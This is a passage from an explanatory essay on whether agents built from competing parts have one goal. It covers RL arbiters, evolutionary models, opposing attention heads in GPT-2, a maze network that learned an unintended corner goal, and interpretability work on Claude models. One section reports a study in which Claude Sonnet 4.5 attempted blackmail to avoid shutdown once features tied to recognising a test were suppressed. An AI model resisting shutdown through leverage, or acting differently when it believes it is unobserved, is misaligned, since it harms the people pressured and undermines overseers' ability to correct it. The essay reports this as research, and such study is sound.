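The trap from the stay-or-act example can also occur in this maze. Suppose the player has a wall on one side and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. With self-centred advisers, the total for walking into the wall is 3γ², because the player stays two steps from every fruit and each adviser's estimate assumes that the player will go to that adviser's fruit next. The total for stepping towards one fruit is γ + 2γ³, because the step brings that fruit closer and puts the other two further away. At a discount factor of 0.9, these totals are 2.43 and 2.36, so the player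 walks into the wall again and again. At 0.4, they are 0.48 and 0.53, so it goes for a fruit. The player can also get stuck without a wall, by circling forever inside a ring of fruit.

The scores followed this pattern. Self-centred advisers did very badly with a discount factor of 0.9, but scored higher than any other method with 0.4. Advisers that tracked the arbiter came close to that score with 0.9. Two undivided deep Q-networks stopped improving at around 20 points, and a simple undivided learner with the same inputs as the advisers came last. These comparisons favour the modular agents because the researchers knew which event produced which reward and had already split the task accordingly.

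The low discount factor works by making the agent short-sighted. At 0.4, a fruit the player would reach on its fourth move is worth only 0.4³, or about 0.06. This does little harm in Pac-Boy, where eating the nearest fruit is a decent plan. But when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the noise obscured the small values of distant fruit. Advisers that tracked the arbiter, with a discount factor of 0.9, then did better than the short-sighted ones, even when the noise in their rewards had 100 times the variance.

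The self-centred assumption was also useful for some advisers. A ghost adviser that tracks the arbiter doesn't observe the fruit, so it can't predict where the player will go, and it overestimates the danger nearby. A self-centred one assumes that the player will dodge. Laroche and colleagues got very good results by combining self-centred ghost advisers with fruit advisers that tracked the arbiter, even with a high discount factor. Ghost advisers only push the player away from things, so they don't create the trap by themselves.

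### Where the common objective comes from

Adding Q-values treats a point of one reward as equal to a point of another. That is reasonable if one team designed all the rewards together, but Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people. In their rabbit world, the food module received 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step the rabbit avoided it. To imitate a module from another programmer, they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10.

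The rabbit's performance was scored separately, with 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. After the change, which made wolves count ten times as much in the agent's objective, an agent that added its modules' Sarsa values settled at a lower score than before. It was no less unified, because it still followed a fixed sum, but that sum wasn't the objective the researchers had in mind.

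One solution was to give the arbiter its own reward, equal to the score. The arbiter then learns which module to rely on in each situation, instead of adding the modules' values, and the agent takes that module's preferred action. Multiplying all of a module's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action it ranks highest, and doing so didn't hurt the agent's performance. The arbiter learned to use the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module when the wolf was far away.

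In this design, the modules' rewards need not be related to the arbiter's. An investigator who found the food and wolf modules and worked out each one's reward would still not know the objective that governs the choice between them. Under Q-decomposition, by contrast, the arbiter has no objective of its own, and the common objective is the sum of the modules' rewards.

Selecting a module has a drawback as well. The agent can only take an action that some module ranks first, so the robot with the fuel and safety modules could never choose the middle path.

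Simpkins and Isbell use a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas to explain why every design has to give something up. We might want an arbiter that works with any set of modules and always takes an action that all of them prefer. Its choice between two actions shouldn't depend on whether a third is available or change when one module's values are rescaled. No module should always get its way. With three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all these conditions. This is a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

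Q-decomposition drops the condition about rescaling, and Simpkins and Isbell drop the one about dictators because they regard their arbiter as a special, benevolent module. Agents built either way can still follow a single rule. The theorem is therefore compatible with a unified modular agent, but it shows that the modules' rankings aren't enough to unite one. The designer, or evolution, has to add something else, such as a common scale or a further objective.

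### Conflict as the best design

An engineer may choose separate rewards for convenience, but evolution could also produce parts that oppose each other. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict, even though the whole has a single purpose. Conflict that seems wasteful can therefore arise even if natural selection acts only on the whole.

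This result depends on the brain having limited resources. Such a brain has to use simpler parts, and the best arrangement of them may be one in which they work against each other. A brain with unlimited resources would gain nothing from internal conflict, because it could work out the best response to every situation.

Imagine an animal that can either forage or hide. Foraging is worth 6 in a rich patch and 2 in a poor one, and the risk costs 4 if there is a hawk overhead and 1 if there isn't. One part of its brain detects only food and always pushes towards foraging, with a strength of 6 or 2. Another part detects only hawks and always pushes towards hiding, with a strength of 4 or 1. The stronger push wins:

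| | Push to forage | Push to hide | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich patch, no hawk | 6 | 1 | Forages |
| Rich patch, hawk | 6 | 4 | Forages |
| Poor patch, no hawk | 2 | 1 | Forages |
| Poor patch, hawk | 2 | 4 | Hides |

The two parts oppose each other in all four situations, yet the animal makes the best choice in each. Neither part needs information about what the other has detected. A neuroscientist who recorded only from the hawk detector would find it pushing towards hiding even when the animal should forage, and might conclude that the animal had conflicting goals.

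Mark Humphrys describes a similar simulated creature in his doctoral thesis. Its "Hide" module always outputs the same action with the same strength, and has no information about why the creature sometimes does something else. A "Food" module also outputs an action, and the creature takes whichever action has the greater strength. The creature forages sensibly, with the same behaviour that a programmer would normally produce with one central program.

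In cases like these, the design has one purpose, though the parts have opposed tendencies. The animal itself may seek something else, since evolution can select for one thing and produce an animal that pursues another. Livnat and Pippenger's result is about what is possible. It doesn't show that any actual brain contains conflicting agents, but it removes a reason for thinking that a brain with opposed parts can't have evolved for one purpose.

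Livnat and Pippenger's later paper, *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (2008), shows that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on a network's complexity, the best decision-maker possible within the limit will make systematic mistakes. This is plausible because small networks can carry out only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Ten yes-or-no facts, for example, give 1,024 possible situations, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign one of two actions to each situation. Someone whose choices are predictably bad in certain situations may therefore have two motives, or may have a limited brain that does as well as it can at one task.

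*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) considers what happens to conflict over many generations. It compares two designs with three modules each. In the modular design, two advisory modules recommend actions, and a motivational module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action. In the unitary design, the advisory modules are also connected to each other, so a change in any module affects behaviour. In the paper's illustrated example, the two designs differ by a single connection.

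Mutations then alter the modules, mostly for the worse. Suppose actions lie on a line and the best action is 0. If a mutation moves one adviser's recommendation to 3, the modular agent still does 0, because the motivational module's reference action is still 0. Even if a second mutation moves the reference action to 1, the agent still does 0, because 0 is closer to 1 than 3 is. Bisin and Iantchev prove that, in a stable environment, a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run.

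Their numerical example shows how common hidden conflict could be. In a stable environment, the modules disagree about the best action in 63% of the population. This disagreement persists because it doesn't affect behaviour, so selection can't remove it. If the environment instead alternates every generation between two states that the agents can't tell apart, the figure rises to 78%, and between 45% and 90% of the population choose a suboptimal action in any given generation. Conflict then helps the population somewhat, because it leaves some members already suited to the next state or only a mutation or two away from being so.

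Bisin and Iantchev's proof that the modular design wins is limited by its assumption that every harmful mutation in the unitary design affects behaviour. Bullinaria's damaged networks suggest otherwise, since a large, distributed network can lose a neuron with little effect. But the point about hidden conflict doesn't depend on which design wins. The modules have different models of which action is best in the same environment, but selection depends on how each action affects survival and reproduction, so their disagreement is closer to a difference of opinion than of aims.

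### Parts that push in opposite directions

The pancreas helps keep blood sugar stable by releasing two hormones with opposite effects. Insulin lowers the level of glucose in the blood, and glucagon raises it by causing the liver to release its stores. Different cells make the two hormones, so an observer who studied only the insulin cells might say that the body was trying to get rid of glucose, while one who studied only the glucagon cells might say that it was trying to accumulate it.

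The body needs both insulin and glucagon because each moves blood glucose in only one direction. Insulin release can fall to zero but no further, so insulin alone can't actively raise glucose. The two hormones can even rise together. After a meal of meat with no carbohydrate, insulin helps the tissues take up amino acids, and glucagon keeps the insulin from lowering blood sugar too far. The heater and cooler running in one room also opposed each other, but the electricity they wasted was evidence of two goals, whereas the hormones together achieve something that neither could alone. So opposition between two parts doesn't settle whether they share a purpose, and an investigator has to ask what would go wrong if one of them stopped.

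Artificial networks can develop parts that oppose each other without anyone designing them to. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned to predict the next word of a text. It contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later positions. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "After Anna and Paul left the café, Paul gave the keys to". Several heads raise the probability of the right answer, "Anna", but a few others consistently lower it.

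Every head in GPT-2 was trained on the same objective, so these heads had no separate reward for being wrong. Wang and colleagues suggested that they might be hedging. The training objective penalises confident mistakes heavily, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. Suppose that in sentences of this kind the model gives "Anna" a probability of 99% and the other name 1%, but "Anna" is correct only 90% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.47. If another part of the model lowers the 99% to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.33. That part improves the model's predictions overall, even though it lowers the probability of the right answer in most of these sentences.

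McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the opposing heads on ordinary text. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's probability. They estimated that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect and argued that it improves the model's calibration by correcting a tendency to repeat words too readily. The head seemed to work against the right answer because Wang and colleagues had studied sentences in which repeating an earlier name is correct.

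This opposition also complicates experiments that remove parts. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of a word and an opposing head responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 1. If a researcher removes the first head, the second has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by only 1, which understates the first head's contribution of 3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several families of models compensated for the removal of single heads, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete and suppression was only one of its causes.

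### Divided and undivided agents with the same task

Modules can also affect how well a system pursues a fixed objective. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained artificial agents on a task that macaques had already learned. A target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and the agent earns a reward only if it stops within 65 centimetres of where the target's centre was. There are no landmarks, so the agent must track its position using its steering commands and a noisy sense of its speed.

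Like the CoinRun agent, each agent had an actor and a critic, and here the critic estimated Q-values. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of each. The holistic version was a single network with memory, in which all the neurons could contribute to every calculation. The modular version had a network with memory followed by one without. Estimating a position from a series of movements requires memory, so only the first network could do it, and the second had to use the result. In the modular critic, only the second network received the agent's current action, so the first couldn't compute accurate Q-values.

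The experiment covered all four combinations of actor and critic, with eight training runs of each. All the agents learned the task, but those with modular critics reached near-perfect accuracy sooner and varied less from run to run. Like the monkeys, the agents tended to stop a little short of the target's centre. Stopping short is sensible when later rewards count for less, because any spot inside the target zone earns the same reward and the near side is quicker to reach. The fully modular agent took more advantage of this than the fully holistic one, so the same reward produced slightly different habits.

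The agents differed more in two tasks they had never encountered. Zhang and colleagues changed how strongly the joystick affected movement in one task and pushed the agent off course at random in the other. The fully modular agent kept an accurate estimate of its position and steered well, as macaques do in the same tests, while agents with less specialised modules did worse.

Zhang and colleagues designed this division to match the structure of the navigation task, and they note that no single architecture can suit every task. The two networks in the modular actor learned together from one signal, with no separate reward for either. The first network's job was to estimate where the agent was, which helps the agent reach a target and doesn't conflict with that goal. An agent that misses the target because it misjudged its own speed may still have been trying to reach it.

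## Integrated networks with competing drives

An undivided network can also have several needs to meet. Dulberg and colleagues compared an agent built from four Q-networks with an agent built from one, and both had to keep the same four internal supplies at a level of 5. The comparison helps separate the effects of dividing a network from the effects of the formula that combines its needs.

### Four needs in one reward

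Dulberg and colleagues put both agents on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different spot. An agent saw the resources on its own square and the eight around it, along with its internal level of each resource. Moving to a square raised each level by the amount of that resource there, and every level fell by 0.004 per step. An agent that stayed at the best spot for water would run short of the other three.

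The undivided network had 1,024 units per hidden layer and the four smaller networks had 500 per layer, so each agent had about 1.09 million parameters. All five networks received the same inputs. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its supplies ran down.

To make the agents explore, the researchers started both with only random moves, then reduced the share of random moves to 1% over a period ranging from one step to 10,000. The undivided agent did better with longer periods. The modular agent did well with any period, and with almost no random moves it matched or beat the best undivided agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's preferences lead the others to new experiences. For example, when the water network has the strongest preference, the agent goes to places that the food network would not have chosen, and the food network learns from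 what happens there.

A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs, and suggests that this may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". The undivided agent also had all four needs, which the researchers combined in its reward.

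The undivided agent's drive was

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the gap between one supply and its set level. The agent's reward was the amount by which D fell. Each module in the other agent had a drive for one supply, √(d⁴), which is just d². The arbiter added the modules' values, so that agent was roughly trying to lower the sum of the squared gaps. To see the difference, suppose that two of the supplies are food and water and that the other two are at their set levels:

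| Food gap and water gap | Undivided agent's drive | Sum of the modules' drives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | √625 = 25 | 25 + 0 = 25 |
| 4 and 4 | √512 = 22.6 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

Lower is better, so the undivided agent ranks a gap of 4 in both supplies above a gap of 5 in one, and the modular agent ranks them the other way round. This difference comes entirely from the formulas, not from the wiring. If the researchers had trained the undivided network to lower the sum of the squared gaps, its reward would have ranked the two states as the modules do.

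Thirst makes food less rewarding to the undivided agent, as it did to the animal with a single drive function, but the modules' needs do not compete this way. Suppose a meal reduces the food gap from 2 to 1. If the agent isn't thirsty, D falls from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If it has a water gap of 3, D falls from √97 to √82, for a reward of about 0.8. The food module's reward is 3 in both cases, because its formula leaves out water. Yoshida and colleagues show that a drive function with these exponents also makes the same meal more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If an agent has no other needs, a meal that reduces its food gap from 5 to 4 gives a reward of 9.

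The formulas complicate the comparison between the agents. Dulberg and colleagues scored both by summing the sizes of the gaps, which gives 5 for the first state in the table and 8 for the second. This score ranks the two states as the modules do, so some of the modular agent's advantage could come from having a reward closer to the score. On the other hand, the researchers gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the undivided one.

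The same problem affects the test in which one supply was frozen at 20 and the undivided agent lost control of the other three. The frozen supply had a gap of 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. With that under the square root, reducing another gap from 2 to 1 lowers D only from 225.04 to 225.00. The reward for that reduction is about 0.03, when it would be 3 without the frozen gap, so the agent had lost most of its incentive to look after the supplies it could still control. The modules' rewards for those supplies did not change.

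Both agents also received an unfamiliar input, since every network received the frozen level. The undivided network may have handled it worse because it was undivided, or because its reward had almost vanished. Training an undivided network on the sum of the squared gaps and then freezing a supply would help distinguish these explanations.

### A maze network with two destinations

In that experiment, the researchers chose all four needs. A network can also develop a second goal that nobody specified. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million parameters to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was later placed anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally reached neither.

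Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

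They improved on this guess by using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The greater each distance, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese. A formula combining the three, fitted to 80% of the mazes, correctly predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of the rest.

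Straight-line distance to the cheese is a strange thing for a maze-solver to depend on. If a wall separates the agent from the cheese, the cheese may be two squares away but twenty steps by the only path, and an agent that wanted to reach it quickly would consider only the steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. They are more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of the number of steps. Leaving straight-line distance out of the formula lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and this distance had little or no effect in several similar networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller blocks.

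Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple goals that depend on context. It has plurality and conflict, since it seeks both the cheese and the corner and often can't go to both at once. Plurality and conflict don't make it disunited, though. Their formula uses the same weights for every maze and correctly predicts the network's behavior in most mazes not used to fit it, so it is a reasonable candidate for a stable rule. But it is wrong about one maze in six. A better formula might account for those mazes, or the network might not have a rule that simple.

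The researchers then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, high numbers appeared where the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels affected behaviour by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influenced the network mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carried other information.

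When the researchers changed just one number out of 32,768, setting a single point in one channel to a high value, the network often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. They describe its representations of goals as redundant and distributed, so a search for a separate cheese module would have missed most of them.

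Mini and colleagues could also influence the two goals separately. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" during a run made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to do so. They made a second "corner vector" by comparing the network's activity in a maze and in a copy that had a path further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects occurred.

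It is less clear that they had changed the network's goal. If Tom is walking to the bakery and someone tells him that it has moved, he will turn round, but he still wants bread. Changing a number on the network's internal map might likewise change where the network places the cheese without changing its attraction to cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as we would expect if the vector mostly encoded the cheese's location.

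The corner vector might be closer to a motive. The researchers think it may raise the priority the network gives to the corner, but it may instead make the network respond as though there were a path there. A researcher could try to distinguish these explanations by looking for an intervention that stops the network from going to the cheese while its activity still shows where the cheese is. The behavioural evidence for two goals doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the network goes to both places without any intervention.

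### Competing features in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports competition inside a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others in the copy, then checked the results by changing the same features in the original model.

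When someone asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Features related to sport pushed it to name one, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. These seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them while familiar names weaken them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

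Lindsey and colleagues could reverse both results. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and the other changes had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers think they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

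We can describe the model as following a rule to decline unless the name is familiar. This is simpler than describing a contest between a drive to answer and a drive to avoid making things up. A program could carry out the same rule by setting its reply to "I don't know" and replacing it if it finds a record. One line of the program would then override another, but we wouldn't say that the two lines wanted different things.

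One of the model's errors fits the simpler description well. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and weakening them eventually made it decline to answer. The model seems to have mistaken recognising the name for knowing the answer, which would explain the error without a desire to please the user.

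One reason to see two tendencies here is that they came from different stages of training. The first stage trained the model to continue text, which rewards plausible guesses. When the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation, the model completed a sentence about Batkin by writing that he plays pickleball. Later training taught it not to guess when acting as an assistant. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise kept preferences from their first stage of training after going through a second.

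Even so, a tendency to produce certain words is weaker than a drive to bring about an outcome. If the model had a drive to avoid false claims, blocking its usual apology should lead it to avoid them in another way, perhaps by giving a vaguer answer or asking who Batkin is. The reply "Hypothetical" is a small hint of such flexibility, but the same features might just favour a range of cautious words. We can't learn much about this from experiments on one-word answers.

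### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides a good test of whether many processes in a network share a goal if they use the same information. It draws on a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and a "global workspace", which makes a small amount of information available to all of them. The researchers looked for something similar in several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

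For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the model's activity that, on average, makes it more likely to produce that word now or later. They then checked which of these directions were active as the model worked. When it completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

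One representation could also serve many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model's answers changed to match. Of 192 such swaps with countries, animals, months and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. About 25 words were typically active at a time, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

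This is fairly good evidence that many processes can read the same information, but it does not show what they use that information for. Two chess players see the same board but want opposite results. Similarly, if a network had one process that favoured spending money and another that favoured saving it, both could use the same bank balance.

Shared information removes some causes of conflict. For example, the advisers in the agent that never moved would have done better with a shared prediction of its next action. Shared information also makes it possible to weigh one aim against another, but something still has to weigh them. A workspace could share information without determining how much each aim counts.

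The model can also do some things without relying on the workspace. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the workspace plays no part in most of what a language model does. A well-practised tendency might therefore affect the model's behaviour without passing through the workspace, so even perfect agreement within the workspace would not prove that the whole model was unified.

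Concepts compete for the workspace, but this isn't necessarily competition between goals. When the model read a list of animals followed by a list of colours, the first colour pushed most of the animals out. The model also had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept in mind. People have the same trouble adding up a bill while remembering a phone number, because they have limited room for both tasks even if the tasks serve the same purpose.

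One of the experiments bears more directly on motives. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Words such as "leverage" and "survival" became active in the workspace, along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. When the researchers suppressed the words connected with fiction and testing, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

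The intervention removed something more like a belief than a desire. The model became much less likely to state that the scenario was a test, and a system with one unchanging set of preferences could act differently when it took the danger to be real. The results are also compatible with a hidden desire to survive, held back by a desire to behave well. The word "survival" doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could be active just because the scenario is about survival. In the other 167 runs the model did not attempt blackmail, so recognising the test was not its only reason for refusing.

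The researchers do not claim to have found separate modules outside the workspace. If we learned whether any exist, we would know more about the network's structure but still not how many goals it has.

### From one loss to one goal

An integrated network can end up with more than one goal even though training adjusts the whole network to improve a single number. The maze network is an example, so being trained on a single number doesn't show that a network is unified either.

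Suppose a network scores each path by adding *a* points if it leads to the cheese and *b* points if it leads to the corner. While the cheese is in the corner, the correct path scores *a* + *b* and every other path scores 0. The network chooses the correct path whether *a* and *b* are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and 3, so all three pairs earn the same reward in training, just as moving right and getting the coin do in CoinRun. When someone moves the cheese, one path scores *a* and another scores *b*, so the network's choice depends on which is larger, which had no effect on reward in training.

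The real training was a little less uniform, because the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block. Near the end of a maze, the network sometimes had to turn away from the corner to reach the cheese. This may be why it goes for the cheese when the cheese is close and otherwise tends towards the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained versions of the network with the cheese always in the corner square, or always within the two-by-two block there. According to Mini and colleagues, these versions never went after cheese outside the top-right region. All the versions had the same architecture and the same reward for reaching cheese, but they learned different goals because the cheese was placed differently in their training mazes.

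The homeostatic agent shows another way a single number can coexist with several aims. Its one reward specified how to trade a shortfall in one supply against a shortfall in another, so the reward is better evidence that the agent had a common rule for weighing its needs than that it had only one need.

Even then, training teaches the rule only where the network gets practice. The homeostatic agent had to choose between its needs throughout its life, and bad choices reduced its reward. Training on a single reward therefore favored consistent trade-offs, at least among the levels the agent had encountered. The maze network had much less practice choosing between the cheese and the corner. We should expect one loss to unify a network's choices more reliably when its training includes many conflicts like those it will face later.

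Language models complicate this further because they learn from text by people with many different aims. A model can become good at predicting both sides of an argument without taking either, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. The forum post *Selection processes for subagents* speculates that a system might acquire several agent-like modules if it learns to imitate people whose preferences conflict and training also strongly favours parts that work towards objectives. Training on a single loss wouldn't rule this out.

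Finally, the number that training improves need not appear anywhere in the finished network. The maze network takes in a picture and produces a move, and its reward of 10 is not part of the picture. Its builders could delete the code that calculated the reward, and the network would still solve mazes. It might have learned an internal estimate of reward, and might even pursue that estimate, but someone would have to study the trained network to find out. The use of a single reward in training doesn't show whether the network learned to seek the cheese, the corner or both.

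## Two cases from brain research: impatient choices and the divided brain

Two famous cases from brain research seem to show that one brain can have competing motives. In one, scans appeared to reveal separate brain systems for valuing money now and money later. In the other, surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

### Ten dollars today or eleven tomorrow

Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, yet would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. The extra dollar costs one day of waiting either way. Economists often describe this pattern with a formula in which a reward u is worth its full amount now, but after a delay of t days it is worth

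βδᵗu

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ in reinforcement learning, and β is a number no greater than 1 that multiplies the value of every delayed reward. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Then $11 tomorrow is worth $8.80, so the person takes the $10 today. When both rewards are a year further away, they are worth $8 and $8.80, so she prefers to wait the extra day for the $11.

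In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen proposed that β and δ reflect the work of different parts of the brain. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Each person chose repeatedly between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger one at least two weeks later. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the same day to six weeks ahead. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid it on the promised date.

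Some areas, which the team called β areas, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. They included the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex. Many receive strong input from the brain's dopamine system, which responds to rewards.

Other areas were equally active whatever the delay. These included parts of the visual and motor cortex, since everyone had to read the options and respond. To find the areas involved in deciding, the team compared hard choices with easy ones. When the amounts differed by 1% or 3%, everyone took the earlier payment, and when they differed by 35% or 50%, everyone waited. For differences in between, choices varied and took about half a second longer. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were more active during these hard choices, and the team called them δ areas.

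The relative activity of the two sets of areas also varied with what people chose. When one option was money that day, the δ areas were more active than the β areas if people chose to wait for the larger payment. If they took the early payment, the two were about equally active, with a slight lean towards β. The team concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one, and compared the two systems to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between drinks delivered minutes apart.

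The original evidence for the patient system was indirect, because an area that is active in every choice, and more active in hard ones, might only be involved in arithmetic or attention. Stronger evidence would be something like a double dissociation, in which damage to one set of areas made people impatient and damage to the other made them unusually patient. The team noted that damage to the prefrontal cortex often makes people more responsive to immediate rewards, which supports the first half of that pattern.

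### A single value signal

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher came to a different conclusion in 2007, after measuring how impatient each of their participants was. They scanned 10 people who chose between an immediate payment, which was the same every time, and a later one that varied in amount and delay. They used each person's choices to fit a hyperbolic formula:

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A higher k means more impatience. Someone with a k of 0.01 per day values $40 in 100 days at 40 ÷ 2 = $20, while someone with a k of 0.04 per day values it at only 40 ÷ 5 = $8.

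Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with how much each person valued the later payment. All three were β areas in the earlier study. If they had responded only to the value of immediate money, their activity should not have followed the value of the later payment, because the immediate payment never changed.

A single value signal could also have produced much of the 2004 result. Immediate money is worth more than the same money later, so an area that tracks value will usually be more active when one of the options is immediate. McClure's team had thought of this, and their findings survived a correction for value. But the correction assumed that people discount at a constant rate, which they estimated at 7.5% a week. Suppose a participant's real values followed Kable and Glimcher's formula, with a k of 0.05 per day. For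 a payment of $20, the two calculations give:

| | Today | In two weeks | In four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic value | $20.00 | $11.80 | $8.30 |
| Value at a constant 7.5% a week | $20.00 | $17.10 | $14.60 |
| Difference | $0 | $5.30 | $6.30 |

The bottom row shows roughly what a constant-rate correction would miss. Its values jump between today and two weeks and then barely change, so they look like a special response to immediacy even though one smooth curve produced them. The separation could have arisen this way, but these values don't show that it did.

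Some later results do suggest that immediacy matters in its own right. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards without choosing between them. They responded faster to immediate rewards, but neither their speed nor the activity in several reward areas differed between delays of 10 and 100 days. They may have ignored the difference between those delays, since nothing depended on it. *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards* (Luo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2009) matched immediate rewards with delayed ones that people liked equally, and still found a bias towards the immediate ones. If one number determined both what people chose and how strongly a reward motivated them, the matched rewards should have motivated them equally.

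The largest body of evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026), which combined 80 fMRI studies with 3,235 participants. Kable is a co-author, so the team is not neutral, but it registered its plan in advance. The team checked how often studies that made the same comparison reported activity in the same place. Of the 24 studies that looked for activity that tracked how much each person valued the delayed reward, 62.5% reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the same point in the striatum.

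Lakhani and colleagues found much less when they compared impatient with patient choices. A two-system account predicts more activity in the reward areas when people take the early payment, and more in the frontal and parietal control areas when they wait. They found neither. The strongest result for patient choices was in the motor cortex, because in most of the studies behind it, participants chose the later reward with the right middle finger and the earlier one with the right index finger.

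Choices that included an immediate reward did reliably produce more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though only nine studies contributed. McClure's team had therefore found a real effect, but in an area that also tracks value in general. By contrast, another meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, does find that impatient choices activate reward areas. However, those areas largely overlap with the ones that track value, and it also finds no consistent pattern for patient choices. On present evidence, the case for a separate impatient system is weak, and the frontal and parietal areas probably help with difficult choices of any kind.

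### Why one signal would not mean one goal

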